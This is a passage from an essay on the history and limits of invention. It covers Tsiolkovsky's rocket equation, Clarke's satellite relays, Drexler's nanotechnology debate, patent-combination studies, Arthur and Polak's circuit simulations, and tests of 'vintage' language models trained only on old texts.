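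The last point is less convincing than the others, because the universal machine also writes on its tape, which holds both the program and the working. This is close to keeping instructions and data in one memory. But ENIAC's builders could have reached a similar idea independently, since the machine's speed gave them a practical reason to look for one. Lecture notes from mid-1945 or later that year show that von Neumann understood the universal machine well. He discussed it as a theory of what machines can calculate, and noted that users of a real computer cannot wait for ever for an answer. He probably wrote the notes after the report, so they don't show what he had in mind when he wrote it.

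Turing's ideas may have reached Manchester more directly, through Max Newman, who had taught him at Cambridge and was involved in the project there. The engineers still had to make the memory work, and Turing's 1936 paper could not help them with that.

### How far ideas can run ahead of machines

The strong form of the claim about imagining fails here, because Babbage described a programmable machine more than a century before anyone had one, and Turing described a universal one 12 years before the Manchester computer ran. The weaker form survives only if ideas can draw on more than devices. Babbage combined gears, pinned barrels and loom cards with de Prony's way of dividing up a calculation, and Turing started from a clerk calculating with a pencil. Both men turned something people already did into something a machine could do. A designer who can draw on any known procedure has far more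 to work with than existing components alone.

Some of the delay had little to do with missing parts. Boole's algebra and the telegraph relay coexisted for some 80 years before Shannon's thesis. The American philosopher Charles Peirce suggested in an 1886 letter that electrical switches could carry out logical operations, but nothing came of it. Someone who had combined these ideas with Babbage's plans might have designed a slow relay computer in the 1880s. Building it would have been harder, because it needed thousands of reliable relays, which the telephone industry later made cheap, and a customer willing to pay for them.

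Better design can also reduce what a machine requires. Difference Engine No. 2 calculated to 31 figures instead of the 21 Babbage had planned for his first engine, with a third as many parts. The improvement came from a simpler design he found while working on the Analytical Engine, not from better gears. By 1866 he had sketched a version of the Analytical Engine small enough to fit on a table, with a reduced store and no card reader. A more capable designer might have reached such simplifications decades sooner, which counts against the claim about limits. The fast electronic computer is different because it needed vacuum tubes, which Babbage could not have obtained by thinking about gears.

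## Rockets, satellites and molecular machines: designs calculated before they could be built

A Victorian workshop could make the parts for Babbage's machines, but other designers have worked out what a device could do before anyone could make its main parts. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler later named this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* compares it to the conceptual first phase of ordinary design, except that it leads to an understanding of what a future factory could produce, not to a product.

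The designer may assume better manufacturing tools than exist today, but not new laws of nature. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the method, excludes wormholes because the physics behind them is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts because they would require scientific progress. It recommends simple designs with wide safety margins because the designer can't test anything, so the conclusion has to hold even if some of the numbers are wrong.

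Drexler often uses rockets as an example. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he points out that people in the early twentieth century understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large space vehicles.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, wanted to send instruments, and eventually people, above the atmosphere. His *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) proposed a rocket after ruling out balloons and cannons. A balloon 58 metres across might lift a kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres, but no balloon can leave the atmosphere. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower might fire a shell to 300 kilometres, but everything inside the shell would weigh about 1,000 times as much as usual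 while it was in the barrel. A rocket avoids this by accelerating gently for several minutes.

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass Δm at speed u, conservation of momentum means that it gains a speed of about u × Δm / m. The same kilogram of gas therefore gives a bigger push later in the flight, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all the small gains produces the rocket equation:

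velocity gain = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. To gain a speed equal to its exhaust speed, a rocket has to burn fuel until its starting mass is 2.72 times its remaining mass. Each further gain of the same speed multiplies this ratio by 2.72, so it is 7.4 after two gains and 20 after three.

Reaching a low orbit takes a velocity gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second. Almost 8 of this is the speed of the orbit itself, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance during the climb. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, roughly that of a gunpowder rocket, the mass ratio is about 12,000, so a rocket that weighed one tonne on arrival would have to weigh 12,000 tonnes at launch. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, which good hydrogen-oxygen engines reach, the ratio is only about 8.5. Fuel then makes up 88 percent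 of the rocket's weight at launch, which is difficult to engineer but possible.

Tsiolkovsky had no such engine to measure, so he calculated the exhaust speed from chemistry. He took the heat that hydrogen releases when it burns in oxygen, assumed that all of it turned into motion, and got 5.7 kilometres per second. At that speed, fuel weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would almost put it in orbit, and six times as much would almost let it escape the Earth. These figures were too optimistic because real engines waste some of the heat and he calculated the effect of gravity during the climb separately. For a low orbit, the true ratio of the rocket's full mass to its empty mass is about twice his. His conclusion still holds, since engineers can build a rocket with a ratio of 8.5, especially in stages that drop off when empty.

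The equation thus showed which fuels were worth trying, decades before anyone could try them in a large rocket, but it answered almost none of the other design questions. Tsiolkovsky proposed cooling the exhaust tube with circulating liquid metal, lining it with carbon or tungsten, and steering with spinning discs or a plate in the stream of gas. He could not tell which of these ideas would work, and he wrote that a full solution would need "a thousand times more work" than he had done.

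That work took decades. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. Whalen reports in *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA, that the Centaur, an American upper stage, was not fully reliable until 1968. It burned hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky had chosen 65 years earlier.

His paper probably did little to shorten the wait. Few people outside Russia read it, and the American Robert Goddard repeated much of the work himself and published it in 1919. This is another case where one inventor could have replaced another, and it suggests the calculation was the easier part of the job.

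### Clarke's relay stations

In 1945 a television transmitter could serve an area only about a hundred miles across, because its signals pass through the upper atmosphere instead of bouncing back to the ground as longer radio waves do. Covering a country required a chain of relay stations at most fifty miles apart, and nobody could build such a chain across an ocean. In *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945), Arthur C. Clarke proposed putting the relays in orbit. He was then a radar officer in the Royal Air Force and had been interested in space flight for years.

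He needed an orbit in which a station would stay above the same place on the ground. A satellite keeps to a circular orbit when gravity supplies exactly the inward pull that its motion requires. This means that GM / r² = 4π²r / T², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, r the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre and T the time for one orbit. Rearranging gives r³ = GMT² / 4π².

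A satellite just above the atmosphere, about 6,650 kilometres from the Earth's centre, takes 90 minutes to complete an orbit. A day is 16 times as long. The square of 16 is 256, and the cube root of 256 is about 6.35, so a satellite that takes a day must be 6.35 times as far from the centre, or about 42,200 kilometres. Subtracting the Earth's radius leaves a height of roughly 35,800 kilometres. Clarke rounded the distance from the centre to 42,000. If the satellite is above the equator and travels in the direction of the Earth's rotation, it appears stationary from the ground, so antennas there never have to move.

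From that height a station can see about 81 degrees of longitude to either side along the equator, or 162 degrees in all. Two stations would leave gaps, but three cover the whole equator with some overlap. Clarke proposed placing them at 30° east for Africa and Europe, 150° east for China and Oceania, and 90° west for the Americas, and linking them by radio or light beams. He estimated that one station could broadcast to everything below it with 1.2 kilowatts, less than half the power London's television service needed to cover an area under fifty miles in radius. Sunlight would power the stations, perhaps by heating a steam engine.

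Few parts of Clarke's proposal were new. Herman Potočnik had proposed the geostationary orbit in a 1929 book, as History of Information notes, and Clarke cited him. Clarke's contribution was to combine that orbit with radio relays and check by calculation that the system would work. He later wrote that if he had not published the idea, someone else would have done so by 1950.

Clarke's stations had crews, and some later accounts treat this as a sign that he could not think beyond the electronics of his day. *Intelsat's twentieth anniversary*, for example, says he thought crews necessary because radio tubes needed maintenance. The 1945 article does not give that reason or say who would look after the radio equipment. It describes living quarters, laboratories and regular supply rockets for a station that people might build purely for science, and then adds the radio equipment. The explanation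 comes from Clarke's own later recollection, reprinted as the foreword to Tedeschi (1989), *Live Via Satellite*. He wrote that he had pictured "maintenance and operating crews" and had not foreseen that smaller electronics, above all the transistor, would make them unnecessary.

If he remembered correctly, Clarke could imagine a relay in orbit but filled in the details with the components he knew, which supports a modest form of the claim about imagining. But in the same article, he also predicted that uncrewed, radio-controlled rockets would soon stay in orbit and send back scientific readings. And Whalen reports that Telstar, Relay and Syncom, three communications satellites of the early 1960s, all used a special kind of vacuum tube to amplify their signals, with no crew to replace it.

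Whalen thinks the article had little lasting effect. He says John Pierce of Bell Labs was probably the first person to compare the options carefully, in 1954 and 1955. Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once, against 36 for the first transatlantic telephone cable, and wondered whether it might be worth a billion dollars. The high orbit still looked doubtful in 1962, when the American military cancelled its satellite for that orbit as too complex, late and expensive. Syncom reached a 24-hour orbit the next year. The first commercial satellite, Early Bird, followed in April 1965, less than 20 years after Clarke's article.

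### The forecasts that failed

People remember these two forecasts because they came true, so the pair is a poor guide to how often such forecasts succeed. Epoch AI proposes studying specific future technologies in this way, under stated assumptions about AI. It concedes that it selected its examples and that the record might look much worse if failed forecasts were included. Reading what else the successful forecasters predicted would partly correct for this selection.

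Tsiolkovsky noticed that lighter elements tend to release more energy per kilogram when they combine. He reasoned that elements lighter than any then known would release incomparably more, and that the ether, a substance many physicists believed filled space, must consist of such atoms. Hydrogen turned out to be the lightest element, and physicists abandoned the ether. He also repeated a false report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air. But his orbital calculations did not depend on these mistakes, because he chose not to count on an exhaust speed above 5.7 kilometres per second for the time being.

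Clarke ended his article by predicting atomic rockets within twenty years. He thought their exhaust would be about a thousand times faster than that of chemical rockets, and that they would reach even the outer planets with fuel making up only a few percent of their mass. He therefore considered it hardly worthwhile to build long chains of relay stations on the ground. No such rocket has flown. Uranium contains far more energy than chemical fuel, but a solid reactor cannot heat its exhaust beyond the temperature at which the reactor melts.

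A rule against relying on new science would have excluded Tsiolkovsky's light elements, but not clearly Clarke's rocket, since physicists had already measured the energy of fission. Clarke had worked out how a relay station would get and use its power, and had done nothing comparable for the rocket. This suggests judging a forecast by how much of the device the forecaster has calculated. But two men are too few to establish a rule, and both were right about something important, while forecasters who were wrong about everything are much harder to find.

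### Drexler's molecular machines

Drexler applied the same method to manufacturing. In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favour the product they want. Drexler proposed molecular-scale machines that would hold reactive molecules in position so that each bond formed at a chosen place. He called a general-purpose version an assembler. He thought that great numbers of assemblers working together could make large products cheaply, with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued from established physics that such machinery could work.

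Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it could not. His first objection was that an assembler would have to control several atoms around each reaction at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. His second was that atoms would stick to the fingers when they needed to be released. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his conclusion that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

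Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that his assemblers did not have such fingers and did not need them. Enzymes position reactive molecules without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that join amino acids into proteins. They continued the argument in December 2003 in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to chemistry in water could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would not use water. The next year, in a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that several scientists shared Smalley's conclusions but none had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water.

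Drexler had the stronger arguments in these exchanges. Ribosomes build complicated molecules in a specified order, and chemists carry out many reactions without water. But a ribosome works with a small set of similar building blocks, in conditions it has evolved to use over billions of years, so it does not show that a rigid machine could build hard materials in a vacuum.

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* that would quickly invalidate it and no obvious breach of physical law, but he sees difficulties. He thinks an artificial technology might instead borrow the operating principles of cells. He says any comparison of the two approaches should cover how hard each is to carry out as well as what it could finally achieve.

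The method also does not show when a design will be built. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, although he accepts that physical law allows advanced nanotechnology. He guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way, which left one to three centuries to go at the same rate. A reader replied that this might be right for human minds but that machine intelligence could speed up progress. Hanson's main complaint was that Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology was possible but then simply assumed it would arrive suddenly.

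Advocates sometimes defend such design work by saying that it brings the technology closer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that people will probably take longer to build a technology if they can't think systematically about it beforehand. That is plausible, but Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's papers are not good evidence for it, since both had so little influence on the engineers who followed.

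Physicists have been able to move single atoms across a surface with the tip of a microscope since about 1990, but this is far short of a machine that assembles useful products. In July 2026, Epoch AI still treated molecular nanotechnology as a future technology and asked how much sooner a large workforce of AI systems might develop it.

### Whether a superintelligence could skip the experiments

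The pseudonymous writer titotal began a long argument on internet forums about whether a superintelligence could design molecular machines by thought and calculation alone. If it could, it might only need to send out a finished design, but if it needed new experiments, it would have to wait for their results.

One participant who sided with the sceptics was running a company that hoped to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. This person accepted that the machines were possible and that AI could find better ways to simulate them, but doubted that the design could be right at the first attempt without new laboratory work.

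Exact quantum calculations are too slow for all but small systems, so chemists use approximations. With the most common one, density functional theory, computing time grows roughly as the cube of the structure's size, so a structure ten times larger takes about 1,000 times as long. The participant pointed out that this method misses van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between molecules that are not bonded to each other, and that designs for molecular machines rely heavily on these forces. The method's basic forms do miss them, though chemists have developed corrections. The participant also reported a more troubling problem, which was that simulations of some of the proposed reactions had given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. Surfaces were especially difficult because their atoms rearrange in ways that simulations using less computing power can miss. William Shockley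 had a similar problem in 1945, when his prediction of an effect in a semiconductor was at least 1,500 times too large because the surface behaved unexpectedly.

A superintelligence could look for a better approximation, but would need some way to check it. Published results are one way, but many of them are wrong or omit important details. The participant compared the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where a billion years of thought would not help.

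Others thought this greatly underestimated what a superintelligence could do with existing data. It might notice regularities that people have missed, prove new simplifications from theory or invent faster algorithms. It could also restrict itself to structures that are easy to predict, or look for a design that works under every plausible theory. One critic imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories, a billion years to think and a very large but limited amount of computing. The critic gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of success without any useful experiments. Given every book and a huge amount of film from 1900, the same team might well reinvent nearly everything invented since, if they made each device much stronger than necessary to allow for mistakes.

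The sceptic objected that this example uses inventions people already know to be possible. The list has the same selection bias as before, because it leaves out whatever looked equally promising in 1900 but turned out to have no practical route. The amount of computing was also generous, at 10³⁰ operations, which would take the largest existing supercomputer about 30,000 years.

Unlike someone guessing the number of hidden fingers, a designer can sometimes choose a device that works whatever the number is. Tsiolkovsky overestimated his rocket's exhaust speed by about 30 percent and was still right that a hydrogen-fueled rocket could reach orbit. Errors often matter more in chemistry, because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of a tenth of an electronvolt in that energy, which is common in approximate calculations,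 changes the calculated rate by a factor of about 50.

A careful designer could avoid some of this by using only reactions with a wide margin between the wanted result and the unwanted ones. But a complete machine needs many different reactions and surfaces, and one bad prediction could stop it working. Nobody yet knows whether there are enough reactions with wide margins to build one. The optimists' own methods also included asking a laboratory for the most useful measurements. That would reduce the number of experiments, perhaps greatly, but the sceptic expected even preparing for them to take years.

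## Testing the view with patent records and simulated circuits

Famous inventions such as the transistor may not be typical. Patent offices also record ordinary inventions, enough of them for researchers to count how often a new invention combines older technologies. Other researchers have tested the incremental view with simulations in which a computer joins parts at random and keeps whatever is useful.

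### Counting components in US patents

In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes describing what is new about it, and Youn and colleagues treated each code as a component. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. There were about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) puts the number of US patents at around 10 million.

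Suppose one patent has code A, a second has A and B, a third also has A and B, and a fourth has C, D and E. The third reuses an existing combination, and the others each introduce a new one. Counting this way, Youn and colleagues found that about 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination and about 40 percent reused an old one, and that these shares hardly changed in almost 200 years. Over that period, 77 percent of patents had at least two codes.

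Until about 1870, the number of codes in use grew as fast as the number of patents, but then its growth slowed sharply. Inventors had used about 150,000 of the codes by the late nineteenth century. Only about 11,000 more have appeared since, even with the triode, the transistor and the integrated circuit, which is far fewer than one new code per hundred patents. In *Most innovations are rephrasings of past techs* (2015), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, Youn compares the patent record to a long novel, whose author can introduce new words or combine familiar ones in new phrases.

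Some of this pattern, which looks like strong support for recombination, comes from the way examiners assign codes. They use existing codes unless an invention seems to need a new one. When the office creates a code, it also adds it to any older patents that fit. For example, if it had created a code for field-effect transistors in 1960 and added it to Julius Lilienfeld's patents, the code would date from the 1920s, and the first field-effect transistor that worked well would count as old technology. Lafond and Kim found important differences between the number of classes the office had at each date and the number obtained by applying today's classes to the past. The slowdown after 1870 may therefore be partly a result of reclassification.

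The 60 percent figure also depends on how finely the codes divide up technology. With 161,000 codes there are almost 13 billion possible pairs, so a pair can easily be new. With only the 474 classes there would be about 112,000 pairs, and many more patents would have to repeat an existing pair. The codes describe only what is new in a device and leave out most of its old parts, so in that respect they understate how much inventors reuse.

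*Sources of inventive novelty* compares the American codes with a second, more detailed classification system and finds the same general pattern. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one system, but both systems sort inventions into categories, and almost anything described that way looks like a combination. *Scientific Creativity*, a psychology article, cites an analysis that broke down each of 100 discoveries and 100 inventions into a combination, and it also treats Einstein's special theory of relativity as a combination of ideas. If relativity counts, it is hard to think of an invention that wouldn't, so finding that inventions are combinations can't show that the incremental view is right and its rivals are wrong.

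The patent records are more informative about how people search. Inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and they return to the same ones much more often than they would if they chose at random. They also tend to stay close to what they know. Even for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, 20 of the patent's 24 codes come from a single class. Youn and colleagues point out that many untried combinations would be useless, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, but they also suggest that professional training and established markets keep inventors working in familiar areas.

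*Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that having more components should in principle make invention easier, but also gives inventors a larger space to search. It credits industrial research labs with a sharp rise in the novelty of American patents, because they replaced collaboration within families with teams of skilled professionals. If that is right, better-organised people got more out of the components they had, which is some evidence against the claim about limits.

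### Words, recipes and drug combinations

Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, tested the incremental view without patent codes. They compared the hypothesis that people make new technologies from scratch out of basic components with the hypothesis that people make them out of complete earlier technologies. As stand-ins for technologies, they used 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 drugs.

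They treated a group of components that occur together as one new component, then calculated how many technologies someone could make, on average, from a fixed number of components drawn at random. Some groups raise this number, but others lower it because every addition to the collection makes a draw less likely to include any particular component. They compare this to children gluing Lego bricks together. Gluing wheels to axles helps, but a child who glues together all the bricks that ever went together will run out of loose ones.

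The smallest example uses the letters a, b, c and d and ten words made from them, ignoring the order of letters and any repeats. One word needs only one letter, and three need only a and d. Someone who draws one letter can therefore make 1/4 = 0.25 words on average. If "ad" is added as a fifth component, that average rises to (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. But for someone who draws three components, the average falls slightly, from 4.25 words to 4.

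Among groups of up to five components in the real data, only about 3 percent of letter groups and 0.02 percent of ingredient groups helped, compared with 44 percent of drug groups. Between 97 and 99 percent of the helpful groups were themselves complete words, recipes or therapies. Fink and Teimouri conclude that people build technologies from earlier complete ones.

This conclusion goes further than the data. The lists have no dates, so they cannot show what came first. All the letters of "read" are in "bread", but nobody made one word out of the other. The test also favours complete technologies, because once a word is a component, a single draw is enough to make it. In the four-letter example, all the gain from a single draw comes from the three words that "ad" already covers. The result shows that complete technologies would be useful components for someone drawing at random, but not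 that inventors used them.

### Arthur and Polak's circuits

A simulation can record the order in which things appear. Arthur and Polak simulated the invention of logic circuits, which take in 0s and 1s and output 0s and 1s. The program started with a single component, the NAND ("not and") gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Feeding the same signal to both inputs reverses it, which makes a NOT circuit, and a NAND gate followed by a NOT makes an AND circuit. With enough NAND gates, engineers can build any logic circuit.

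The program also had a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. Each need was a truth table, which gives the correct output for every possible input. At each step the program randomly chose and wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits, then checked the result against the list. It kept the new circuit if the circuit matched part of some need better than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts. It could then use that circuit as a single component in later ones.

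In runs of 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers (four binary digits each) or check whether they were equal. Progress came in bursts. Arthur writes in *The Nature of Technology* that a full adder, which adds one column of digits, might appear after 32,000 steps and larger adders fairly soon afterwards. The same simple circuits appeared in a different order in different runs. Some designs included useless parts. For example, one 4-bit adder contained an extra 3-bit adder whose output was unused. When a better circuit replaced an old one, parts that only the old one used could disappear too, sometimes many at once.

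The largest circuit was an 8-bit adder, with 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Each of the 65,536 input combinations could produce any of 512 output combinations, so there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions, only one of which adds correctly. Guessing at random would be hopeless, but the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps when Arthur and Polak limited the list of needs to those they thought useful for building adders. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder.

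### How small adders lead to larger ones

A full adder adds three binary digits, one from each of two numbers and one carried from the column to the right, and produces a sum digit and a new carry. One of the program's circuits, TECH-712, combined a full adder with an AND circuit. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the AND circuit produces a carry of 1 from the two right-hand digits, 1 and 1. The full adder adds this carry to the left-hand digits, 1 and 0, and gets 10. These are the first two digits of the correct answer, 100, or 4 in decimal.

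TECH-712 got the last digit wrong, but the program kept it because it partly met the need for a 2-bit adder. The program later added an exclusive-or circuit, which produces 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Given the right-hand digits 1 and 1, this circuit produces 0, the correct last digit.

Keeping partial successes greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a design requires 12 correct choices, and a random choice is right one time in ten. Getting all 12 right at once takes about a trillion attempts on average. If the program can save its progress after every three correct choices, it needs about 1,000 attempts for each of the four stages, or about 4,000 in all.

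Arthur and Polak tested this by removing the full adder from the list of needs. The program then failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, it sometimes found a 2-bit adder before it finished a full adder, because partial solutions to one also helped with the other. Similarly, Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication.

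The failed runs also show how little the program understood. The shortened list still included OR circuits and the 1-bit adder, which adds two digits without a carry from another column. An engineer who understood carrying could work out in minutes how to make a 2-bit adder from three 1-bit adders and an OR circuit. The first adder adds the right-hand digits, the second adds the left-hand digits, and the third adds the carry from the first to the sum from the second. The OR circuit then combines the two remaining carries.

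### What the experimenters supplied

Although the program chose its circuits blindly, Arthur and Polak already knew how adders work when they chose the needs those circuits had to meet. Their short list resembled a series of lessons in addition. They say the needs would ideally have come from agents in the simulated world, but they left this out to keep the simulation simpler.

The program often failed to produce circuits for truth tables filled in at random, and these tables also worked less well as intermediate needs. The method depends on goals with a regular structure, such as an adder, which repeats the same operation in each column. Real technology has some structure of this kind, since an amplifier is useful in both radio and radar, but nobody knows how much of what remains to be invented has it.

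Harsh's MIT master's thesis, *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation* (2011), found another kind of guidance in the original program, which by default worked on only the next three unsolved goals in a list ordered from simple to complex. When Harsh removed this limit, the program started on the harder goals much earlier but never finished many of them.

### Repeating the experiment

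Harsh ran Arthur and Polak's code and confirmed that it regularly produced complex circuits. When he allowed it to reuse only complete solutions, it could not fully solve even some fairly simple goals, so partial solutions like TECH-712 were essential. Raising the number of components it could combine in one step from 12 to 24 gave his best results, but raising it to 100 made them worse. He shows only one run for each of these changes, so chance may explain some of the differences.

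He also found that progress slowed as a run continued, the opposite of what some theories of recombination predict. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* points out that, if inventions come from combining earlier ones, their number should grow faster than exponentially. Harsh suspected that the simulation lacked something human inventors have, such as the ability to learn. He admitted, though, that he had measured how correct the circuits were rather than how valuable they were.

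Harsh had expected better results from genetic programming, a method that keeps a population of designs and mixes parts of the more successful ones. It failed to produce even a full adder. He thought it failed mainly because it had no reliable way to reuse a finished circuit as a component, but also because his population of 1,000 designs was too small. Other researchers had used hundreds of thousands or more for similar problems. His result is therefore weak evidence that reuse is necessary.

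Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, varied the number of simulated inventors. In each trial, one, two, four or eight inventors built circuits separately and then put them in a shared pool. Each run had 16 goals and lasted up to 100,000 trials. A single inventor never met all the goals in 20 runs. Two did so in 2 of 20 runs, four in 11 of the 19 runs that counted, and eight in all 20, after about 53,000 trials on average.

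Even so, groups produced new kinds of circuit more slowly than their size would suggest. Eight searchers were less than eight times as fast as one, because they all had to wait for certain key circuits before they could make many others. This somewhat supports the claim about limits. But every searcher in the simulation searched equally blindly, so the experiment doesn't show how a more capable one would do.

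### Blind search and search guided by theory

Arthur and Polak say that engineers have already solved the problem of designing efficient circuits for such functions. They wanted to study how complicated things can evolve, and their program, like natural selection, couldn't plan ahead. They compared their result to work by Richard Lenski and colleagues on biological evolution, in which complex features also appeared only if simpler ones were useful first.

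A designer who knows the theory doesn't need each intermediate step to be useful. For any truth table, the designer can make a small circuit to detect each input whose output should be 1, then join these circuits with ORs. This works even for the random tables that the program failed to solve. The method would take a huge number of gates for an 8-bit adder, so an engineer would instead copy the way people add on paper and connect eight full adders in a row, using about 70 NAND gates. The engineer still needs the gates, as the claim about building implies, but can design the adder even if nobody has built or wanted a 2-bit adder before.

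The simulation is therefore good evidence that blind search needs stepping stones, but it gives little reason to think that a far more intelligent designer would need the same ones. How many a designer can skip depends on how well theory predicts what a design will do. A computer can work out exactly what a logic circuit will do before anyone builds it. William Shockley could not predict the behavior of his slab of silicon that precisely in 1945. Some of Walter Brattain's later experiments were closer to blind search, though neither man was choosing at random from everything in the laboratory.

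The simulation can also be sped up by using a faster computer. Arthur's quarter of a million steps took about 20 hours, and a computer 1,000 times faster would need about 72 seconds. Physical experiments are harder to speed up. If each step had required making and testing a new crystal, and each crystal had taken a day, the run would have lasted almost 700 years. A designer with a good theory could avoid most of those trials, but probably not all of them.

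## Language models trained only on old texts

The simulated inventors had no theory to guide them, so these experiments could not show which steps a well-read designer might have skipped. Language models allow a more direct test. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of text, and in doing so picks up much of the knowledge in it. Researchers can train one only on text from before a chosen date and see whether it arrives at inventions or theories that people produced later. The AI researcher Owain Evans called models trained this way "vintage" language models. They mainly test the claim about imagining, because a model that produces text can describe a device but cannot build one.

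Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch.

### The 1911 test and the Einstein Test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this test could show whether an AI system has general intelligence, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on these tests.

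In May 2026 five researchers proposed a more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough and collects what people knew before it. The system trains on this material and receives a description of the problems scientists faced at the time, worded to avoid revealing which clues turned out to matter. It can also ask for experiments. If people could have obtained the results in that period, a team supplies them. If not, the system may suggest another approach for the team to carry out. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The proposal does not specify how much time and computing power the system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

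Allowing experiments makes the test much more relevant to the incremental view. John Bardeen could not have learned from reading how many electrons get trapped at the surface of a particular piece of silicon. A test limited to old text can show only which ideas people could have reached by thinking, but if the system can also obtain new measurements, the test could also show how many experiments a better designer needs, which bears on the claim about limits.

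### talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

They suggest testing such models on inventions and discoveries made after the cutoff, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They have not published a result for any of the three, so talkie is not yet evidence for or against the claim about imagining.

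Xerography would be a good test of recombination because it combines two effects that people knew long before 1931. A photocopier's plate holds an electric charge in the dark and loses it where light falls, and powder then sticks to the parts that are still charged. Turing's paper would be a harder test, because Kurt Gödel published his method of coding formulas as numbers in 1931, just after the cutoff. A description of a helicopter would prove little, since inventors had been trying to build one for decades. The transistor would also be a poor test, because the US Patent Office issued Julius Lilienfeld's first transistor patent in January 1930 and talkie may have been trained on it.

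The closest thing so far to a test of new ideas involves programming. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and had them write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. This measure is generous, since a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt at a problem would solve it about 63 percent of the time. The vintage models still did far worse than modern models of the same design, although they improved slowly with size.

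All their correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a one-character change could also occur by chance in 100 attempts.

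Talkie's forecasts are a poor guide to what informed people expected in 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reproduces an answer in which it predicts that steamships in 2026 will take ten days to travel between London and New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The answer probably reflects the many older books in the training text more than the latest engineering journals.

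### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936. It also has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, even though Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with signs of later origin. Later text may still get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a later edition adds a preface or footnotes. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

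Even a little leakage can spoil a test. At 500 tokens a page, 260 billion tokens is about 520 million pages. If one page in a million came from after the cutoff, the model would have been trained on about 520 pages of later text, and any one of them could describe the invention being tested.

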